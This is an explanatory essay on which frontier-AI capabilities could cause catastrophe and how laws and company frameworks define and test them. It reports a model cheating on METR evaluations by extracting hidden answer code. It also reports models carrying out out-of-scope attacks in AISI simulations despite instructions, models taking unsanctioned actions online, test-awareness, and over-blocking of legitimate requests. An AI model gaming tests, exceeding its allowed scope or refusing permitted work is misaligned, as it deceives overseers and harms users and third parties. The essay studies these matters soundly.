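# Identifying AI capabilities that could cause catastrophe, and governing them across rival companies and states

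## Background: frontier models, their developers and what counts as a catastrophe

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A capability is something such a model can do when someone, or the model itself, makes full use of it. Some capabilities affect the risk of catastrophe far more than others. For example, the ability to find flaws in a power grid's software matters more than the ability to translate poetry. Researchers, companies and governments therefore face the questions of which capabilities could lead to a catastrophe and whether the same limits should apply to every company and state whose models have them.

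### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images, and gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business news site CafeF.

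The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and after each guess a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because such knowledge helps it predict text such as chemistry textbooks. This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. On 5 November 2026, Baidu published a base model called ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base for developers who want to adapt it themselves. CafeF explains that it had acquired its knowledge but had not been trained in conversation, so it was not ready to use as a chatbot.

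Developers then train the base model further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and works through long problems. Developers also use it to teach the model to refuse certain requests.

Finally, a developer or customer can connect the model to tools, such as a search engine, a programming environment or a whole computer, and let it act repeatedly, using the result of each step to choose the next. Such systems are called agents. Tools can greatly improve a model's performance. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, an article from a South Korean news site, gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, scored 36.8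 without tools and 63.9 with search and code execution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 56.3 to 63.6, so a gap of nearly twenty points closed once both models had tools. Some of the gain may come from finding answers that people have posted online. Even so, a test without tools would have given a poor idea of what a user could do with the model.

### Why developers find new abilities late

Developers choose a model's training text, tasks and scale, but not the abilities that result, and they often learn of an ability only when somebody tests for it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues observed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that frontier models display new capabilities their developers often did not foresee, and that a developer could therefore produce a model skilled in deception or weapons design without seeking those skills.

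Simple arithmetic accounts for some of the surprise. If a task takes *n* steps, the model fails at each step with probability *e*, and one failure ruins the whole task, the chance of success is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. OhmyNews calculates that over twenty steps, a model with a 15% error rate per step finishes less than 4% of the time, while one with a 5% error rate finishes about 36% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a third therefore makes success about nine times as likely. The formula is a simplification, because real agents sometimes notice a mistake and go back, and errors tend to cluster. But it shows how steady progress on small steps can produce an abrupt change on long tasks.

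Users also discover new capabilities after a model's release, as they try new prompts and attach new tools. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted testing to continue after release. They also recommended that developers study smaller, earlier models for warning signs and use those to forecast the results of a larger training run.

Abilities that can cause harm usually have legitimate uses too. An engineer repairing a program and a criminal breaking into it both start by looking for the flaw, so a model that helps one can help the other. Anthropic's releases of 9 November 2026 illustrate this overlap. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical blog, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it mainly to organisations that pass its verification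 programmes. Anthropic also claims that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version, which implies that the earlier safeguards were stopping a fair amount of legitimate work.

Some developers try to prevent harmful capabilities by filtering training data. CafeF reports that Tencent removed material that teaches cyberattacks from the training data of its Hy4 model, and that the company's own security laboratories then found no outstanding risk in the model's attack skills. This is weak evidence that filtering works, because Tencent was testing its own product and the model might have been no better at attacking if the material had been left in. Even with filtering, general programming skill, which every developer wants, carries over to cyberattacks.

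### Who builds them at the end of 2026

Few companies can afford to develop frontier models. The European Union's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimated that between 5 and 15 companies worldwide have models covered by these rules.

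Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are the leading developers in the United States. They release models so quickly that there is little time to study one before the next appears. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counted 12 major models from the four companies between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 since the start of the year. All of these models are proprietary, so customers use them through the developer's service or a partner's and never hold the model files.

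The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Zhipu AI. Estimates of how far behind they are vary with the measure used. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores, along with estimates that the lag was three to six months in September and may have since grown to nine, as the United States has tightened access to advanced chips. The index had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which somewhat lowered the Chinese models' relative standing. On GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis's test of professional tasks in fields such as finance and law, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of the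 tasks, DeepSeek's model 5.4% and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 2.7%. The exam scores above show that the gap can disappear when models use tools. An average lag of some months across many tests is therefore a poor guide to the lag on any one dangerous capability.

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a service, then published its parameters on 4 November. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, calls it the largest open-source model in the world. The download is about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight specialised graphics processors, which a company or a funded criminal group could obtain but a household could not. Moonshot cannot recall copies once they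 have been downloaded. Mistral AI, a French company and Europe's best-known developer, has also published the parameters of many of its models. Companies decide whether to open a model release by release, and they can change course. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that it would open its top model, Qwen3.8-Max, but three months later it kept the successor closed.

### What counts as a catastrophe

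California and the European Union have both written definitions into law, and the definitions differ in more than the size of the harm.

California's statute is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, contains the full text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

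- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, as well as lawful activity by the federal government. The figure of 50 has little theoretical basis. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, which would have excluded an incident with 70 victims that the law now covers.

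The European Union's AI Act has no such figure. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. Because the definition is relative, a model that can help to build a weapon today will still be able to do so in two years, but by then the frontier will have moved on and its capabilities, read literally, will no longer qualify. California's law also covers only frontier models, but legislators acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant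 catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives more detail. Developers may sign it, and the European Commission accepts it as a way of complying with the Act. It lists features that make a risk more serious, such as harm that outpaces countermeasures, is hard to reverse, or can be set off by a handful of people. It also names four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

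Suppose a gang of five people uses a frontier model to attack an electricity network. They pick the target and approve each step, while the model finds the flaw and writes the code. The attack destroys equipment worth $2 billion, twice California's minimum, but on the most natural reading it falls outside the state's definition. It involves none of the listed kinds of weapon, people supervise it throughout, and the model does what its users ask. A lawyer might argue that a gang that tricked the model past its refusals had taken it out of its developer's control, but the statute requires the model itself to evade that control. The attack plainly counts under the European Code, which covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors.

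A developer who followed only California's definition would look for the ability to carry out an attack unaided. A developer who followed the Code would also look for the ability to make five mediocre hackers as effective as fifty experts. In practice the difference is smaller than it appears, because a model that can guide the hackers through an attack may well be able to complete it alone. But under California's definition, the same attack by the same model would count if the hackers started the model and left it to work unattended, and would not count if they carried out the attack with its guidance.

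The gap is wider for manipulation. A campaign of personalised falsehoods that swung a national election would be a central case under the Code but would match none of California's routes. Even where the two use the same phrase, they can mean different things by it. *All Governances Papers*, a catalogue of policy work from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, says that "loss of control" appears in both documents but that policymakers lack a shared understanding of what it means. For California, the model must evade control. Under the Code, the test is whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, and they could lose that ability by becoming dependent on it, even if it had never evaded control.

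### Where the idea of dangerous capabilities came from

The phrase gained its present use in May 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues published "Model evaluation for extreme risks". The 21 authors included academics, policy researchers and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which already competed with one another. Developers at that time tested models mostly for bias, truthfulness, offensive language and the copying of protected text. The paper brought together early work on whether a model could contribute to extreme harm. It suggested that such harm could mean tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption such as a war between states. The death toll is hundreds of times California's figure for deaths and injuries, and the damage is at least a hundred times the state's figure.

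They proposed testing what a model can do separately from what it is inclined to do. As a rule of thumb, they said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or if it pursued harmful ends itself. They listed nine dangerous capabilities but did not claim the list was complete.

| Capability | What it could include |
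|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding flaws in computer systems, writing code to exploit them, avoiding detection once inside |
| Deception | Constructing believable falsehoods, predicting a lie's effect, impersonating a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing beliefs, promoting a narrative, talking people into acts they would otherwise refuse |
| Political strategy | Planning how to gain and use influence among many actors |
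| Weapons acquisition | Getting access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones, including biological ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many steps and adapting them to obstacles in unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, or making the people who build dangerous ones much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and real use apart; having knowledge of itself and its surroundings |
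| Self-proliferation | Escaping its environment, earning money, buying computing capacity, running further AI systems |

Most of these reappear in some form among the fourteen capabilities listed in the European Code. The Code also includes broad ones, such as using tools and handling images and sound. Shevlane and colleagues had deliberately left out generically useful skills like browsing the internet, although they accepted that such skills could contribute to harm. The longer list leaves out less, but any current frontier model has several of the capabilities on it, so having one of them does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. The 2023 paper partly addresses this problem by considering combinations of capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to require several dangerous capabilities at once, and they pointed out that a model need not have them all,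 because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can supply whatever is missing.

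## What a capability is, and how it differs from a tendency, a safeguard or a use

To determine whether a model can do something, such as break into a company's network, testers must first specify the task, the required success rate, the budget of time and computing power, and the tools the model may use. Let P(*T*, *B*, *S*) be the highest success rate that anyone could get from the model on tasks of kind *T*, with budget *B* and tools *S*. The model has the capability at level *r* if P(*T*, *B*, *S*) ≥ *r*. This definition doesn't depend on what the model tends to do, how its developer restrains it, or what its users want from it.

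### Task, success rate and budget

An AI system's success rate can vary greatly between similar tasks, so there is no single answer to whether it can do AI research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on AI agents in the company's own research, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

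The effect of the success rate is easiest to see in the work of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mainly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is in human time, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for four hours.

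Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original test set. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model that could complete one-hour software tasks. The law would apply to Opus 4.5 if the required success rate were 50%, but not if it were 80%.

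METR's curve has the form *p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.5 give a *b* of about 0.58. On this curve, the model should complete about 72% of one-hour tasks, and its 95% horizon would be around two minutes. That last figure is a long extrapolation, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate a rule requires.

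The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar doesn't measure reliable performance. This is a good objection when judging whether a model can replace an engineer. It has less force for many kinds of attack, because an attacker can often try again. With a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five attempts at 50% give a 97% chance, and thirty attempts at 10% give 96%. The formula assumes that failures are independent and don't hurt the attacker's later chances, and sometimes neither is true. A model may get stuck at the same point every time, or its first failure may alert the victim. The right success rate to use as a bar therefore depends on the threat model, the step-by-step account of how the harm would come about.

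Measured capability also depends on how much computing power and time a test allows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that raising the limit on computing power changes both the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the most advanced AI seems to improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into AISI's hardened test network. A 24-hour limit would therefore have turned most of its successes into failures.

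Even with all four conditions fixed, the measurement can be very imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR (2026) had already enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because the tasks were different. A more basic problem is that no scale of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*), so a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

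### Elicitation, and why a failed test proves little

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, more tools or further training. It matters because a model can have an ability and still fail a test of it, by refusing the request, running out of budget or stopping too early.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a measurement of the effect of stopping early. The test, ExploitBench, divides the work of attacking a web browser's software into 16 graded steps. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 steps in one uninterrupted attempt. When the test software told it to keep trying each time it gave up early, the average rose to 12.61. The gain is modest, but it came from a single automatic message, and a determined attacker could try many better ideas over several months.

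Developers can reduce refusals by giving testers a less restricted version of the model, such as Anthropic's "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards. Even then, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

When a model fails a test, the result shows that the testers did not get it to succeed with the tools and budget they had. AISI treats even positive results as evidence of a model's minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

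A pass can also overstate what a model can do. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support the conclusions people draw from them. A computer can score the tasks, they involve no other agents, and few penalise mistakes. A model that passes may do worse in a real organisation, where an early mistake can ruin the work that follows.

### Capability and tendency

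A tendency is how often a model does something in a given kind of situation when it could do otherwise. Testers often try to study tendencies separately from capabilities. For example, when METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, it assessed how much the model could speed up AI research but did not try to assess its alignment, or whether the model acts as its developer intends.

A model's capabilities and tendencies can be hard to separate in practice, because a tendency to cheat can spoil the measurement of a capability. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270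 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered neither figure reliable.

AISI studied tendency more directly in a simulation published in September 2026. It gave models a security-testing task in an artificial environment with no access to live systems, and switched off the classifiers that normally detect and block dangerous activity. It counted how often each model completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of its task. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

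Astra's rate of completed attacks is about 4.6 times Sol's. This rate is the share of runs in which a model tries to attack, multiplied by the share of tries that succeed. A more skilled model would complete more attacks even if it tried no more often, so the ratio does not show that Astra is 4.6 times as inclined to attack.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, allows a rough estimate of the difference in skill. Astra succeeded in 59% of multi-stage attack scenarios and Sol in 27%, a ratio of about 2.2. If the same ratio held in AISI's simulation, skill would account for a factor of 2.2 and inclination for the remaining 2.1. The models were much closer on two sets of narrower tasks, where Astra scored 100% on both and Sol scored 94% and 85%. If those tasks are the better guide, inclination would account for a factor of about four. The calculation is crude because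 the two organisations set different tasks. Skill also affects how often a model tries, since a model that notices more ways to attack has more chances to choose one.

However, OpenAI says its own alignment tests show that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports one simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. These results and AISI's may both be accurate, because Astra may behave better in most work but worse in the particular situation AISI built.

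The details of AISI's simulation support this kind of reading. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, so a clear "no" from a person might have lowered the rate. But Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what was in scope, so ambiguous instructions cannot explain all of the attacks. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

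Tendencies can also vary widely between models on the same task. When AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found on the live internet.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Like the 5.2 versions described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic released both models on 1 September 2026. At launch, only approved organisations in the United States could use Mythos 5.1 (eWeek, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

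Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity and flags any conversation that seems to concern cybersecurity. A separate AI model then helps decide whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's services, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a complete attack in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench. Fable's filters were triggered in every one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so its results almost matched those of Opus 4.8. A regulator who tested Fable as customers receive it would therefore rank it with Opus 4.8. Testing the underlying model would place it with Mythos, and that ranking is the relevant one if somebody steals the parameters or gets round the filters. Anthropic says that getting round the filters is extremely difficult but not impossible.

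### Use, and models that anyone can download

Use is what people do with a model, such as repairing a program or breaking into it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, according to AISI, an attacker with a capable model would still have to turn its abilities into a working operation, get into the target's network and avoid any security team that is watching.

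A developer that runs a model on its own servers has some influence over how people use it, because it can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It loses these powers over an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro once people have downloaded it. Filters like Fable's are separate software that a downloader can leave out. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are part of its parameters, but a downloader can remove them with further training.

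Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release would be a sturdier safeguard. In October 2026, AISI tested this on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools rather than general-purpose models. It found that filtering the training data was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. An open-weight model's capability therefore includes whatever users could restore or add by training it further, and a developer that tests only the published version will underestimate that capability.

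### Should governance start with capability?

Some people would assess capability first because it limits the harm a model can cause. If a model cannot help to build a biological weapon even when someone makes full use of it, neither a malicious user nor a harmful tendency in the model can change that. The same limit applies to harm from malicious users and from unauthorised action by the model itself, both of which OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra must address.

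*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses this reasoning to prevent misuse. The company first tests whether a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and adds safeguards only if it could. A developer can then argue that a model is safe in one of two ways. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability. In a "red teamed" case, the developer accepts that the model has the capability but presents evidence that skilled testers, acting as attackers, could not get past the safeguards.

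Another reason to start with capability is that good behaviour is difficult to prove. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a thousand clean runs, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents a day for a model run a million times a day. Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

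Proving that a model lacks a capability is also difficult, but testers can train the model to try as hard as possible and see whether it still fails. They cannot use this method for tendencies, because training a model to misbehave would change the tendency they wanted to measure.

The opposing view is that a capable model can be safe if it behaves well and has good safeguards. Fable, for example, has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, yet Anthropic concludes that it gives the public no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 did. A rule based only on the underlying model would apply equally to both products and might keep Fable's programming and scientific skills from the public. Developers cannot easily avoid this problem by removing the dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no reliable way to do this, and that trying may damage beneficial uses.

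Both positions depend on things that are hard to establish. The capability-first argument requires an upper limit on what the model can do, but a test gives only a lower bound, the most that these testers got out of it. An inability case is therefore only as strong as its elicitation, and it weakens as users find better tools. The opposing view holds only if the model behaves well in untested situations, the safeguards withstand attackers more persistent than the testers, and the developer keeps control of the parameters. These conditions also become harder to meet as capability grows. AISI warns that sandboxing, which confines a model to a sealed-off environment, and monitoring could both become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

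There is a stronger case for assessing capability first to decide which models need further proof of safety. A model needs little further proof if it falls far short of a dangerous capability even when testers try hard to elicit it. If it has the capability, its developer has to show that its behaviour and safeguards are good enough. Anthropic can at least attempt this for Fable, because it controls the servers and can correct a filter that fails. The developer of an equally capable open-weight model could not rely on filters or monitoring, and would have to show that the model stays safe no matter who retrains it.

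## Working back from a catastrophe to the capabilities that would enable it

Before testers can look for dangerous capabilities, someone has to decide which capabilities are dangerous. One way is to start from a catastrophe and work backwards, asking what would have to happen first and which of those steps AI could make easier. Meta's policy on catastrophic risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, relies on this method, which specialists call threat modelling. Meta argues that the outcomes it wants to prevent will change less over time than the abilities of any particular model.

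The method has five steps:

1. Name the outcome, how large it is and who would bring it about.
2. Draw the chain of steps that leads to it.
3. Find the steps that stop people now.
4. Ask which of those steps AI could make easy.
5. Ask what would still stand in the way.

### Ladders and gates

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (CSIS, 2026), by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains the method using the analogy of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials, staff and access. Criminals, laboratories and states all start with some rungs in place, and AI can add others by writing code, making plans or troubleshooting failures. The gate's height represents how hard the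 harm is to bring about, not how severe it would be.

On this account, a skill counts as a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". It is especially dangerous if it lets more people cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal.

How much an AI model's answer helps someone build a nuclear weapon depends on what they already have. An ordinary person with an excellent AI adviser would still have no enriched uranium, precision manufacturing or specialised facilities. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has much of this, and may mainly lack know-how. CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower this barrier for such states, for example by helping with decisions about centrifuges.

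### A worked example: investment fraud

Suppose one criminal organisation takes $10 billion from victims in a year through long investment scams. In these scams, a fraudster befriends a stranger online over several weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Meta counts large-scale fraud of this kind as a catastrophic outcome.

The gang has to find targets, make contact, keep up each conversation for weeks, obtain payment, and move the money before a bank freezes it.

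Labour is a serious obstacle. In an invented example, the average victim loses $50,000 and one conversation in 200 ends in payment. To steal $10 billion, the gang would need 200,000 victims, which means 40 million conversations. If one fraudster can complete 500 conversations a year, finishing within a year would take 80,000 people, and few gangs could recruit, pay and hide that many.

A model that could hold such conversations convincingly, in any language, would remove most of this obstacle. The gang would still have to collect and launder about 550 payments a day through banks that look for this pattern. Conversation alone might be enough for an organisation that already had a laundering network, but not for a newly formed gang. Meta therefore also lists the abilities to run tens of thousands of realistic accounts and to move funds through chains of accounts while adapting to anti-money-laundering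 controls. The exercise turns a vague worry about persuasive chatbots into three abilities that testers can examine separately.

CSIS adds that an evaluation should consider whether the same capability also strengthens the defence. This matters a great deal for fraud, which Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses as an example of a threat that might shrink once it appears, because early losses would lead banks to invest in detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI. Meta's decision to list fraud and Karnofsky's doubts about it reflect a disagreement over whether criminals or banks would adapt faster. Threat modelling can identify that question, but answering it requires evidence about banks.

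Outsiders can rarely check a company's chain from capability to catastrophe in this detail. Meta publishes the catastrophic outcomes it considers, along with brief scenarios and some example capabilities, but withholds the full steps while it works out how to balance transparency against security.

### How companies choose which outcomes to prepare for

A team could trace causal chains from AI capabilities to thousands of bad outcomes, so companies need criteria for choosing among them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five. If a capability creates a risk that meets all five, OpenAI makes it a "tracked category", tests for it before release and prepares safeguards. Meta's four criteria overlap heavily with OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI drew on an earlier version of Meta's policy.

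| Criterion | OpenAI (2025) | Meta (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm | The same, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm | No separate criterion |
| Severe (Meta: "catastrophic") | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, with no figure |
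| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI | The same, using existing tools but no general-purpose AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following | The same |

Meta announced its current version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026). OpenAI's criteria may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version on 1 September, when it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold.

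Finding and exploiting software flaws clearly meets the criterion of being a plausible route to severe harm, because each step from a flaw to a break-in is familiar. OpenAI does not yet track a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, because it considers the threat models too immature. It keeps this ability in a separate group of "research categories".

Software attacks are also measurable, since testers can see whether an attack worked. Help with nuclear weapons fails this criterion because, OpenAI explains, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI adds that the physical barriers are high. Few people would doubt the severity of a nuclear attack, so here whether OpenAI tracks the capability depends on whether it can test for it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only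 specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI partly answers this objection by committing to study its research categories. But it attaches only "potential" responses to them, whereas a tracked capability that reaches the "High" threshold requires safeguards before release.

Help with biological weapons easily meets the severity criterion. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and removed it from the framework. The company now deals with political manipulation by setting usage rules and investigating misuse.

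Guiding a novice through the creation of a known biological weapon counts as net new, because the tools of 2021 offered a novice no comparable guidance. Writing one convincing fraudulent email does not count, since any fluent fraudster could do that in 2021. Writing ten million personalised emails for a few dollars might count, because the criterion includes scale and cost.

What counts as new depends heavily on the baseline. If testers compared each model only with its predecessor, twenty successive models that each raised an attacker's chance of success by 5% might all look harmless, even though together they would multiply that chance by about 2.7. OpenAI's fixed date and Meta's comparison with a world without general-purpose AI both avoid this problem. CSIS recommends comparing a model with the tools an actor already has. Those tools would now include earlier models, so this comparison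 could hide the accumulated increase.

AI self-improvement meets the last criterion, in OpenAI's view, because AI research could accelerate too quickly for humans to oversee and be impossible to reverse. A slight bias in a program that screens job applicants does not meet it, because the harm builds up over years and employers can correct it once they notice. Meta's fraud outcome is a borderline case. Each victim feels the loss at once, but total losses take months to reach billions, and banks can respond in that time.

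### Tripwires and precursory capabilities

Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wanted companies to plan safeguards before they needed them. He proposed that they commit to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, which he called a "tripwire", and to delaying the model's release or further development if necessary. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

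Two of his criteria, a plausible threat model and very high potential damage, resemble the companies' own. He looks for a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. His other criteria are that the capability might arrive relatively soon, that its description can guide the design of a test, and that the safeguards could be difficult to build. The last criterion excludes risks with a quick, cheap remedy, which a developer can apply as soon as the risk seems real. Help with biological weapons meets this criterion, because making a model refuse reliably and protecting its parameters from theft could both require breakthroughs.

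He arrived at six candidates:

- Advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.
- Enabling moderately resourced states to develop such weapons as well as a top team of experts could.
- Raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services.
- Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws.
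- Making professional persuasion far more effective for each dollar spent.
- Automating AI research or greatly accelerating it.

Karnofsky called the list a sketch and said that no in-depth public report yet supported any of the threat models. He thought the case for very high damage was weaker for the cyber tripwires than for some of the others. Less than two years later, one of the cyber tripwires became relevant when OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

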